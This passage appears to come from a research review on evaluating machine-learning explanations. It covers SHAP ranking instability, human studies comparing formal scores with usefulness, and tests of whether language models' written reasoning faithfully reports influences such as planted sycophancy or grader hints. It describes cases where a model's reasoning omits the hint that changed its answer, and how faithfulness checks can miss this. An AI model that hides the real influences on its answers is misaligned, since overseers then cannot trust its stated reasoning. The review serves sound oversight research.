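Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. The proof assumes only the situation in step 1. If two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each will come first in half the models. Any fixed order is then wrong for half the models, and two new training runs will disagree half the time. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, the closely related features "worst perimeter" and "worst area" of a tumour had a flip rate of 48% across 50 retrained models.

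For this to happen, the features have to be close to interchangeable as well as correlated. In a simulation of two correlated features with different effects on the outcome, the order never changed, even at a correlation of 0.95.

To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if any pair of correlated features appeared in its less common order of importance in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. Part of that gap comes from the criterion, since one unstable pair is enough and datasets with more features have more pairs. Caraker and colleagues write in their introduction that the "most important feature" changes in 68% of datasets, but their survey didn't measure this, since an unstable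 pair could be near the bottom of the ranking.

They propose training several models and averaging the attributions. The averages for interchangeable features move closer together, and they are ranked as tied. In simulations, averaging over 25 models cut the flip rate from 16–19% to 3–4%. Harder cases need more models. The two breast cancer measurements still swapped ranks 29.8% of the time with 25 models and stopped only with 50.

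Ties make the ranking less decisive, and averaging can also misdescribe an individual model. If the lender's model uses 3d + 2.5q, delinquency does count for more in it, so a tie misdescribes the model used to refuse the applicant. Caraker and colleagues distinguish explaining one model from explaining what a training procedure tends to produce, and they say that their result is not a criticism of SHAP, which correctly computes the Shapley values of each model. An applicant who wants to know why she was refused needs an explanation of the model used in that decision, even if retraining could change the ranking, but a scientist who wants to know which measurements predict cancer should prefer the average.

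### Axioms without a task

That reply can also be made to the other theorems. A Shapley value divides the difference between an output and a baseline output according to Shapley's rules. These results show that people use the division to draw conclusions it was never designed to support, about slopes, guarantees or other models, not that the division itself is wrong. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) similarly complains that researchers usually justify these methods by their axioms, while the meaning of the numbers as importance "remains ambiguous".

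Completeness, linearity, symmetry and the null feature axiom constrain how the numbers relate to one another and to the model, regardless of what anyone will use them for. If the toy lender's applicant can correct only one entry in her file, she needs B, which takes just four runs of the model, but if she wants every point on her record accounted for, she needs something like A.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then looking for the method that performs it best, even if that just means running the model repeatedly. This is good advice for a lender who already knows which questions to answer, but it is harder to follow for a developer exploring an unfamiliar model who doesn't yet know what to ask.

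## Do formal scores predict how well explanations serve people?

A lender who has defined the task precisely still needs to know whether applicants do it better with an explanation that scores well, and only an experiment with people can show this. Several research teams have computed formal scores for explanations and tested the same explanations on people. Some asked participants how good the explanations seemed, while others asked them to predict a model's output or judge whether its answer was right.

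### Do people prefer explanations that score well?

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) studied counterfactual explanations for models that predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, which of seven obesity levels a person belonged to, and whether a patient had heart disease. They generated counterfactuals with one standard method and selected 85. Each of 167 people recruited online rated 12 examples on a four-point scale for whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings.

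The researchers compared these ratings with seven metrics. Four measure how many features a counterfactual changes, how large the changes are, how far the changed case lies from real cases, and how independent the changed features are of one another. The "oracle score" is high if a second model also supports the new classification. The "trust score" is high if the changed case is closer to real examples of its new class than to those of any other class. The last metric, "completeness", is unrelated to the attribution axiom of the same name. It measures how much of the total importance of the five features with the largest SHAP values belongs to features that the counterfactual changes.

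Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score had a statistically significant correlation with the average rating, and that correlation was just 0.31. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1. The results also varied greatly between datasets.

| Dataset | Counterfactuals | Main correlations with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | −0.38 to −0.64 for number of changes, size of changes, distance from real cases and independence |
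| Obesity | 30 | 0.37 to 0.52 for independence, trust score and "completeness" |
| Heart disease | 25 | None significant |

The signs of the correlations are hard to interpret. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred mushroom explanations with fewer and smaller changes. But 1 was the best rating and 4 the worst, and they don't mention reversing the scale. If they didn't reverse it, a negative correlation would mean that people preferred more changes. The strength of the correlations is the same either way.

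The researchers also tried to predict the ratings from all 127 combinations of metrics. On average, every type of statistical model they used did worse than guessing the average rating. In the case they present in most detail, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best combination explained 33% of the variation. Some of that was probably luck, since it was the best of 127 attempts on only 25 counterfactuals.

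Within a single dataset, the study could reliably detect only large correlations, of about 0.5 or more. Liedeker and colleagues argue that this is enough, because a metric that could replace human raters would correlate strongly with their ratings. That is reasonable, but the study could easily have missed a weaker relationship. With 25 counterfactuals, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.4. Average ratings also varied little between counterfactuals, perhaps because the same method generated all the counterfactuals, and this makes correlations harder to find.

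The study provides little evidence about faithfulness, because the researchers counted a counterfactual as valid only if it changed the model's output. All valid counterfactuals were therefore true of the model, and the metrics measured other qualities.

Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, found similarly weak relationships between formal scores and human ratings for systems that answer questions from Wikipedia and select sentences to support their answers. They tested ten real systems from a public leaderboard and five artificial ones, some of which gave random answers or random supporting sentences. Five crowdworkers rated each system, for a total of 75 workers, and each worker saw 25 questions. Among other things, they rated whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct and understand how the system had reached it.

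Most rank correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5. Factor analysis, which groups measurements that tend to vary together, grouped the scores for answers with people's ratings of correctness. It grouped three scores that depend at least partly on the explanation with people's ratings of the explanations, but the leaderboard's main score was not one of them.

The leaderboard compares the selected sentences with those chosen by human annotators, so these results don't show whether people like faithful explanations. The study is more relevant to what happens when developers compete on a single number. Over successive twelve-month periods, the correlation between the main score and the human ratings fell from moderately positive to negative in some cases. Schuff and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being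 a good one when it becomes a target. The trend is suggestive at best, because the study included only ten real systems.

Two studies from 2021 compared automatic scores with human ratings of explanations in words. In the study by Kayser and colleagues, the best of ten scores had an average correlation of 0.29 with human ratings. In the study by Clinciu and colleagues, the best of eleven had a correlation of 0.39, while people's ratings of clarity and informativeness had a correlation of 0.82 with each other.

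### Do high-scoring explanations help people predict a model?

People may approve of an explanation without learning anything from it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, therefore tested whether heatmaps helped people predict an image classifier's output. They recruited 1,150 participants online for three tasks:

- Husky or wolf: the classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
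- Leaves: the classifier distinguished two plant families whose leaves non-experts cannot tell apart by shape.
- Foxes: the classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the examples were mistakes.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs and then predicted its outputs for seven new images. Most groups saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test, because a heatmap can give away the output without teaching people how the classifier works. One group saw no heatmaps, and a control group saw heatmaps made by software that didn't use the classifier.

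The researchers calculated utility by dividing a group's accuracy by the accuracy of the group without heatmaps and combining the three rounds. A value of 1 means no benefit. Asterisks mark results significantly better than those without heatmaps.

| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
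| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Heatmaps can help people predict a model's outputs. By the last round of the husky and wolf task, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted 84% of the outputs correctly, compared with 63% for those who had seen no heatmaps. But on the fox task, no method improved on having no heatmap, and Grad-CAM had the lowest utility.

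Colin and colleagues then compared utility with deletion, a score based on removing the highest-ranked pixels first. They found a weak relationship that may even have been negative. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. This is good evidence against choosing a heatmap for users by its deletion score alone. It doesn't show that greater faithfulness makes explanations less useful, partly because the comparison covers only six methods and deletion is an unreliable measure of faithfulness.

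### Do they help people judge an answer?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 laypeople to decide whether an image classifier's label was correct. Everyone saw the image, the label and the classifier's confidence, and most groups also saw an explanation. One group saw heatmaps from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier. Another saw the three most similar training images from the class the classifier had chosen. Half the participants judged labels for ImageNet's wide range of objects, and half judged labels for dog breeds.

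| Additional information | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The researchers deliberately made the test hard. The classifier had mislabelled two thirds of the images, and half of those were adversarial images, altered slightly to fool it. With unaltered ImageNet pictures in their usual proportions, people who saw heatmaps made the right decision 6 to 8 percentage points more often than an automatic rule based on confidence, but people without heatmaps also beat the rule by 4 points.

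The heatmap that ignored the classifier did about as well as Grad-CAM on both sets of images. It could not have been a faithful explanation, since it contained no information about the classifier. People's accuracy in such a task is therefore weak evidence that a heatmap is faithful, though this doesn't prove that faithfulness is useless.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared people's decisions with the pointing game and two similar scores. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.15 to 0.22, and all the others were between −0.12 and 0.07. All three scores depend on boxes people drew around the objects, so they don't test faithfulness. The comparison used only images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Accepting the label was always the right decision, so the correlations can't show whether high-scoring heatmaps help people catch mistakes.

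A smaller test with 11 machine-learning researchers gave a similar result. Those who saw similar training images made 76.7% of their decisions correctly, compared with 68.0% for those who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, but one group had only six people and the other five.

In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) gave people and a classifier the same partly hidden photographs of happy and angry faces. Three attribution methods ranked the pixels, and a program revealed between 5% and 60% of each image, starting with the highest-ranked pixels. The 62 participants recognised the emotion most easily with guided backpropagation and least easily with the plain gradient. The classifier's accuracy produced no clear ranking of the methods.

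A likely reason is that the classifier was poor. According to an earlier paper about the experiment, *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019), it was right about only 59% of the faces in the dataset, while always answering "happy" would have been right for 61%. An experiment with such a classifier is unlikely to produce a clear ranking, even if some of the explanations are much more faithful than others. The participants were also identifying the emotion in the photograph, not predicting the classifier's output, so their results mainly show how recognisable each method left the face.

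### Where have scores and people agreed?

In 2021, *Explain, Edit, and Understand* reported that no automatic metric was known to correlate with any human measure of explanation quality. There is now at least one clear example of such a correlation, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024). The paper studied units, the individual parts of an image classifier that respond to particular patterns. In a standard test, people see images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then decide which of two new images activates it more.

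Zimmermann and colleagues automated the same test. Their program measures how similar each new image is to the two sets of examples and estimates the probability of choosing correctly. A unit's score is the average of these probabilities. For 767 units that people had already been tested on, the correlation between the program's scores and human accuracy was 0.80, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that random variation in the human results allowed. When the researchers averaged the results for each model's units, the correlation was 0.98.

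They also used the score to predict which units in two models people would find easiest and hardest, and then tested 236 people. The predictions were right, with a correlation of 0.85. Choosing extreme cases tends to increase a correlation, but the earlier result of 0.80 didn't depend on that.

This is strong evidence that a computer can predict human performance on a well-defined task. The score probably works so well because the program is given the same test as the people and each question has a right answer. But it measures utility, not faithfulness, since the example images do activate the unit and the test is whether people can work out the pattern from them. The method also relies on some human data, because its similarity measure had been adjusted to match human judgments and one parameter was set using 5% of the tested units. After that, it scored over 70 million units in 835 models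 without more human input.

Another approach is to train a program on people's ratings. For *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) collected 633,000 ratings from 24 trained annotators, covering 20 explanation methods for image classifiers. The best version of the program predicted ratings of whether an explanation matched how the annotator would explain the class with a rank correlation of 0.50, and ratings of whether it was easy to understand with a correlation of 0.25. Individual annotators' ratings had correlations of 0.84 and 0.72 with the most common rating on the same two questions.

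The researchers then let the program choose the heatmap that people would probably like best for each image. Its choices had an average faithfulness correlation of 0.063, slightly better than the 0.058 average for all the methods, so in this case likeable heatmaps were no less faithful, though both values are close to zero. When the researchers generated heatmaps purely to maximise predicted approval, these heatmaps highlighted invented areas and left out others.

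Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, trained a program to predict how people would rate a SHAP explanation from its attribution values and two formal scores, faithfulness and stability. The explanations were for a model that estimates how likely a football shot is to produce a goal. The researchers recruited 175 people who knew football, and five people rated each of 1,050 explanations.

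The program had a 64% chance of ranking an explanation that people considered good above one they considered bad. Guessing would achieve 50%, and an adapted version of Kazmierczak and colleagues' method achieved 53%. The program reached 67% to 99% in tests with simulated ratings, but the faithfulness and stability scores partly determined which explanations counted as good in those tests. The result with real people is modest, but it is better evidence of agreement. It doesn't show that faithfulness alone predicts approval, because the program had access to the attributions and learned from the ratings.

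Other reports of agreement are more indirect. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) says a positive correlation is already established between how well an explanation helps someone predict a model's behavior and how useful people consider it. It then has a program make the predictions instead of a person. That is risky if the program is a language model, because *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) finds that the model can ignore the explanation and rely on what it already knows about the task. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) presents a faithfulness metric that agreed closely with language models' judgments of 100 explanations. The metric also agreed with human scores, but these came from what the paper calls a "small, informal human study".

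### Why do the results differ?

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Suppose the toy lender refuses anyone with more than 5 points. We give people attribution A or B for its applicant and ask what would happen if she corrected two of her four adverse factors. To answer, they add the entries for those two factors and subtract the total from 9.5. There are six possible pairs.

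| Test | A = (2, 2, 3, 2.5) | B = (4, 4, 3, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity for pairs (lower is better) | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Pairs for which people predict the exact score | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Pairs for which people predict the decision | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

A and B have the same infidelity, but B is better for predicting the score and A is better for predicting the decision. A's errors are smaller and never put the applicant on the wrong side of the limit. B has one large error, which is the prediction that correcting both history and utilization would reduce her score to 1.5 and get her the loan, when her score would be 5.5. Human error doesn't cause the difference, because everyone in this example follows the instructions perfectly.

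People also have limits that formal scores don't account for. As Colin and colleagues point out, a list of all a classifier's parameters would be completely faithful, but nobody could use it to predict the output. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defines an explanation as faithful if some program could use it to predict the model's output, and as "simulatable" only if people could. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), which uses programs in place of human users, warns that people struggle with complex explanations and that an explanation's presentation can affect their decisions.

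Colin and colleagues tested whether the complexity of the heatmaps, measured roughly by compressed file size, explained their results. Simpler heatmaps were more useful on the husky and wolf task, but the leaf task showed no clear pattern. The fox heatmaps were not unusually complex, so complexity doesn't explain why they failed.

The researchers' preferred explanation is that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a classifier, but not which features of those parts mattered. If a heatmap highlights a fox's ears, it doesn't show whether the classifier responded to their length, shape or colour. This matters less when the highlighted areas are as different as snow and grass. To test the idea, they used software that approximates human judgments of visual similarity. The more alike the highlighted areas of the two classes were, the less the heatmaps helped, and the fox heatmaps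 had high similarity for every method. The three tasks also differed in other ways, so this is not conclusive, but it plausibly explains why even a perfectly faithful heatmap might not help.

An accurate explanation of a mistake can also make the mistake more convincing. Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations tended to make people accept the wrong label on the adversarial dog images. The heatmaps often highlighted a large part of the dog's body, which looks like a sensible reason for naming any breed.

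Finally, most of these studies compare too few methods to measure a correlation precisely. With six methods, as in each of Colin and colleagues' tasks, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.8. With three methods, as in Biessmann and Refiano's experiment, two unrelated rankings have a one-in-six chance of being identical. Testing more participants makes each method's result more accurate but doesn't solve this problem.

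### How reliable are human judgments?

A weak correlation can also result from unreliable human ratings. A standard formula from psychology shows how much random error reduces it:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the ratings)

If two measures each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 between them will appear as 0.3, and a perfect correlation will appear as 0.5. This weakening is a concern in Liedeker and colleagues' study, where individual raters agreed poorly and averaging their ratings produced only modest reliability.

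Kazmierczak and colleagues report much better agreement, from 0.73 to 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But they compared a randomly chosen annotator's rating with the most common of five ratings, including that annotator's own, so these figures are somewhat inflated. Stradiotti and colleagues removed explanations on which people disagreed too much. This makes the remaining ratings more reliable but excludes the cases where it is least clear what a good explanation is. They also excluded participants who never marked a feature as wrong, some of whom may have found nothing wrong.

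Even perfect agreement would not show that the raters were right. Most of the law students who saw Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading rules trusted a model despite its hidden use of race and gender. The football fans couldn't see how their model worked either. They marked an average of 1.8 features as wrong in explanations they rated poorly and 0.7 in those they rated well, but the explanations may have described some of those features accurately.

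It is also unclear how many qualities people can judge separately. In Liedeker and colleagues' study, a single factor accounted for 74% of the variation in answers to the five questions. The researchers took this as evidence of one coherent notion of quality and averaged the answers. But participants may instead have formed a general impression and repeated it. One question was about the accuracy of the model's prediction, so that impression may have depended partly on whether they agreed with the model.

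Schuff and colleagues describe other influences that have little to do with quality. In one of their experiments, a word's length affected how important people thought it was in a text heatmap. A 2012 study found that scientific arguments that were easy to understand convinced laypeople more and led them to underestimate the limits of their knowledge.

Users' ratings do not always predict how well a system helps them. In a 2020 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, which Schuff and colleagues also summarise, participants used two decision-support systems. They trusted one of them more and rated it as more helpful, but performed significantly better with the other. A formal score that matched these ratings perfectly would have been higher for the system they performed worse with, so a low correlation with ratings is not enough reason to reject a score.

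Measuring performance avoids this problem because the answers are right or wrong, but what people already know can still distort the results. In the husky and fox tasks, Colin and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect outputs, so that someone who just named the animal would predict the classifier's output only half the time. Nguyen and colleagues estimated that already knowing a class changed people's accuracy by about 1 to 6 percentage points, while the largest difference between any two types of explanation on ImageNet was only 4 points. In the ImageNet test, Nguyen and colleagues also excluded anyone who missed any of ten easy check questions, so their results come from unusually careful users.

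Average accuracy can also hide harm. Guided backpropagation helped Biessmann and Refiano's participants recognise the most emotions, but when the classifier was wrong, people who saw those images tended to make the classifier's mistake more often than those who saw the others.

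## Can language models and their explanations be judged by machine?

Experiments with people are slow and give noisy results, so researchers increasingly give the same tasks to language models. Language models also write many of the explanations that need checking. They often produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the answer, and they can explain an answer afterwards if asked. These explanations are harder to score than attributions because they give no numbers and may not name particular features.

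Suppose the toy lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads an applicant's file, writes out its reasoning and then decides. It refuses an applicant, and the written reasons are a short history and high utilization. A computer can test this explanation in several ways, mostly by changing something and running the model again.

### Does the reasoning mention a planted hint?

A researcher could add a note to the file saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the decision changes from approval to refusal, the note very probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention the note. The score is the share of such cases in which the reasoning does so. This is a form of planted ground truth, since the researcher knows one thing that affected the decision. It doesn't test for influences that nobody planted.

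A person or a program still has to decide whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automatic classifiers to the same reasoning and got overall faithfulness rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. The ranking of the models also depended on the classifier, with one version of Qwen placing first under one and seventh under another.

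*Lie to Me* (2026) breaks down the two more extreme results and covers 12 models and more than 3,000 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. Of the two classifiers, one combined a key-phrase search with a majority vote of three language models, and the other was a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.

| Type of hint | Acknowledged, combined classifier | Acknowledged, single model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (somebody's opinion) | 97.3% | 53.9% |
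| Consistency | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Unethical information | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grader (how the answer will be marked) | 80.6% | 77.7% |

For sycophancy hints, 883 cases passed the combined classifier but failed the single model, and only 2 did the reverse. Random mistakes would not be so one-sided, so the classifiers probably apply different standards. For example, reasoning might mention the manager's note and then argue for refusal on other grounds, and it is debatable whether that acknowledges the note's influence. The single model may also have missed some acknowledgements because it saw at most 8,000 characters of the reasoning, with the middle cut out of longer texts.

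### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

Another approach is to change the reasoning itself. Tamera Lanham and colleagues proposed the first four tests in the table in 2023, and Martin Tutek and colleagues added the last in 2025.

| Test | What the researcher does | What should happen to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short and asks for the answer | It changes |
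| Adding mistakes | Puts an error into one step and lets the model continue | It changes |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with dots | It changes |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the first part and lets the model continue | It stays the same |
| Unlearning | Alters the model's parameters to remove the knowledge used in one step | It changes |

The original versions record only whether the answer changes. Later versions measure how much the probability of the original answer falls, which gives a finer score.

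Early answering and filler tokens work much like comprehensiveness, and they share some of its problems. Reasoning that stops in the middle of a sentence is an unusual input, so the model may behave erratically. A model might also settle on refusal as soon as it reads the file and then list the factors that led to it. Deleting that list would not change the decision, even though the list is accurate.

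Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank proposed CC-SHAP, which does not alter the text. It uses Shapley values to calculate how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and then compares the two sets of contributions. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a high score means that the same words influenced both. Because CC-SHAP relies on Shapley values, it shares their difficulties, including the choice of baseline.

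### Blocking the path from the reasoning to the answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, treat faithfulness as a question about routes. Information can travel from the prompt to the reasoning and then to the answer, or it can go straight from the prompt to the answer. They set three conditions for faithful reasoning:

- Sufficiency: the answer is nearly certain once the reasoning is known.
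- Completeness: once the reasoning is known, the prompt provides almost no further information about the answer. (This is unrelated to the attribution axiom.)
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

To test the last two, they use the model's attention, the mechanism that lets it draw on earlier text as it writes. A program can block attention from the answer to the prompt, or from the answer to the reasoning, and compare the resulting probabilities with the normal ones. Their necessity score blocks the reasoning:

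necessity = sum over answers a of p(a | prompt, reasoning) × log [p(a | prompt, reasoning) / p(a | prompt)]

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the lender's model normally gives refusal a probability of 99%. If that drops to 60% without the reasoning, the score is 0.46, but if it drops only to 95%, the score is 0.02. A higher score should mean the model relies more on its reasoning.

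Jia and colleagues checked their scores on two models, using difficult science questions for which a hint had changed the model's answer. Four language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. By that standard, Qwen3-8B was faithful in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The KL necessity score ranked the two models in the opposite order. The sufficiency test ranked them in the same order as the judges, as did scores based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt or the reasoning.

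Jia and colleagues conclude that the KL score is biased and unreliable by itself. One possible reason is that the hint already contains the answer, so blocking the reasoning might change little even when the model's reasoning openly reports following the hint. In that case, the score measured something different from what the judges assessed. The score's successes are also weak evidence, because a score unrelated to faithfulness would still rank two models correctly half the time.

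A more basic difficulty is that misleading reasoning can satisfy all three conditions. Suppose the manager's note leads the lender's model to write a one-sided argument about recent inquiries, and the model refuses the applicant because of that argument. The reasoning is enough to predict the refusal, the prompt adds nothing to that prediction, and a different argument would have led to a different decision. But the reasoning never mentions the note. Tests of whether a model uses its reasoning therefore can't replace tests of whether the reasoning leaves something out.

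### Do the tests agree with one another?

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* compared two scores for explanations that models wrote for their own answers. The first averages three tests, including whether the model's prediction changes when it rewrites the explanation to support another answer. The second edits the explanation slightly so that it supports another answer, shows it to the model with the original question, and checks whether the model switches answers. The two scores gave opposite results for 50.4% of explanations across all six datasets, and disagreed on about 48% of one set of commonsense questions.

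The two scores disagree about half the time, as two coin tosses would. But the exact rate depends on the cut-off the researchers chose to turn the first score into a yes-or-no verdict, which was its 75th percentile in each dataset. The second score was much stricter on school maths problems, where about nine in ten disagreements were over explanations that the first score passed and the second failed. A model that follows any explanation in its prompt would always pass on the second score, even if it had reached its original answer in some other way.

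A more demanding way to compare tests is to train a model to do well on one and see whether it improves on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, built a system called FaithMATE for this purpose. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes several chains of thought for each question.
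2. A program scores them with one faithfulness test.
3. The researchers train the model either to imitate the best-scoring chain or to prefer it to the worst.
4. They measure the trained model on all the tests.

They used three small models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. They left out the hint test because Young had shown how much its results depend on the classifier.

| Trained on | Measured on | Cases that improved |
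|---|---|---|
| One of Lanham's four tests | Another of the four, science questions | 45 of 72 |
| One of Lanham's four tests | Another of the four, logic questions | 51 of 72 |
| One of Lanham's four tests | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Lanham's four tests and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 |

If Lanham's four tests had nothing in common, we would expect about 36 improvements out of 72, so they seem to share something, but not much. Training on added mistakes made the paraphrasing result worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the paraphrasing test rewards a model for ignoring changes to the text, while the other tests reward it for reacting to them. Unlearning improved results on the other tests most consistently, and Sun and colleagues recommend it as a training target. But it is hard to use for mathematics or code because the same numbers and symbols occur in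 many unrelated steps.

The table counts improvements of any size, and most were small. The average gain was between 0.01 and 0.02 on tests whose scores mostly range from −1 to 1.

It is also unclear whether the trained models became more faithful. In one example, a model had to choose a good way to improve health and picked a spa trip. Before training, its reasoning included doubts that a spa trip would improve health. After training, the reasoning was that rest is healthy and a spa trip is restful. The new reasoning fits the answer better, but it may not describe more accurately how the model chose. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that no gold standard exists and do not claim that their tests are valid.

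### Editing a model so that the faithful explanation is known

Causal Diagnosticity, the method in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tries to supply the missing standard. It extends diagnosticity, the probability that a metric gives the more faithful of two explanations the better score. Random numbers can serve as an unfaithful attribution, but random words would be too easy to reject as an unfaithful written explanation, so the method edits the model's stored knowledge instead.

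For example, they make one copy of a model treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher and another copy treat her as a lawyer. Both copies answer no when asked whether she is a singer. "She is a researcher" should be a faithful explanation for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. For the first copy, a good score should be higher for "she is a researcher" than for "she is a lawyer".

The researchers tested seven scores with two models on four kinds of question: fact-checking, analogies, counting objects and multi-step reasoning. The table ranks the scores by their average over the eight combinations. CC-SHAP appears twice because it can score both written reasoning and explanations that follow the answer.

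| Score | Average diagnosticity | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, written reasoning | 0.56 | 0.32–0.94 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.55 | 0.51–0.61 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.55 | 0.35–0.90 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.51 | 0.41–0.60 |
| Filler tokens | 0.49 | 0.27–0.82 |
| Early answering | 0.46 | 0.29–0.75 |
| Simulatability (whether the explanation helps a program predict the answer) | 0.02 | 0.01–0.08 |
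| Counterfactual edits (whether the explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer) | 0.00 | 0.00–0.00 |

Choosing at random would give 0.50, so even the best averages are poor. Paraphrasing was the most dependable and beat chance by a statistically significant margin in five of the eight combinations. None of the scores beat chance on multi-step questions.

The values near zero are misleading because the last two scores usually give both explanations the same result, and a tie counts as a failure. The yes-or-no versions of Lanham's tests had the same problem. On fact-checking with one model, the early answering test scored 0.03 in its yes-or-no version and 0.75 when it measured changes in probability.

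The results also depend on whether the edits worked. To check this, the researchers compared the probabilities that each edited model assigned to the two explanations, assuming the faithful one should be more probable. The faithful explanation was more probable in nearly all the fact-checking cases but in less than half of the analogies. The label "faithful" may therefore be wrong for many of the analogies, the task on which CC-SHAP got both its best and its worst results.

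Fact-checking provides the clearest evidence because the edits succeeded there. The filler-token test ranked the faithful explanation higher 82% of the time with one model and 28% with the other. A developer who validated the test on the first model and used it on the second would usually choose the unfaithful explanation.

### Replacing the human with a simulator

People can test an explanation by using it to predict what a model will do. A language model can attempt the same task, and researchers then call it a simulator. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) made this approach popular. Its explanations describe when a single neuron, a small computing unit of a network, becomes active rather than why the model gave an output.

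*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the method as using three models. The first, GPT-2 XL, is the model under study. The second, GPT-4, is given passages of text with a neuron's activity on each word, and writes a short explanation such as "active on words about weather". The third, also GPT-4, is given only the explanation and new passages, and predicts the neuron's activity on each word. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

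No human rates the explanation, and it can't score well just by sounding convincing, because the score depends on how well the simulator's predictions match the neuron's real activity. OpenAI reported in its announcement that the vast majority of explanations scored badly, although more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

A good correlation still leaves open whether the explanation captures what the neuron does for the rest of the network. Bills and colleagues therefore had a stricter score, which replaces the neuron's activity with the simulator's predictions and measures how much the model's output changes:

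ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activity / change in output with average activity)

Perfect predictions leave the output unchanged and score 1. Predictions score 0 if they disturb the output as much as replacing the neuron's activity with its average would. This method takes much more computation than the correlation, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

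*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons respond to all and only the texts their explanations cover, and whether the neurons have the causal role the explanations imply. It found faults in even the most confident explanations. The research group EleutherAI pointed out that the correlation can overrate broad explanations. For example, if a unit is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", a simulator that predicts activity on every "stop" can still get a high score.

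Later researchers mostly moved from neurons to latents, which are patterns of activity in one network that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts. Latents are often called "features", but they are not input features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended automatic explanation to millions of latents. Its software replaced word-by-word prediction with simpler questions. In detection, the scorer reads a passage and judges whether the latent is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the scorer is given a passage with some words marked and judges whether they fit the explanation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that detection and the use of open models together cut costs by a factor of about 150.

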